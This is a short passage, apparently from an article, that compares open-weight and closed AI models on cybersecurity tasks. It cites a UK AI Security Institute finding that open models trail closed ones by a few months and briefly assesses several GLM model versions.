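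Government tests suggest a smaller gap in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

GLM-5.3 is a strong open model that trails the best closed models by a wide margin on the newest tests. GLM-5.4 may be considerably better, but it is too early to rank it without published scores.
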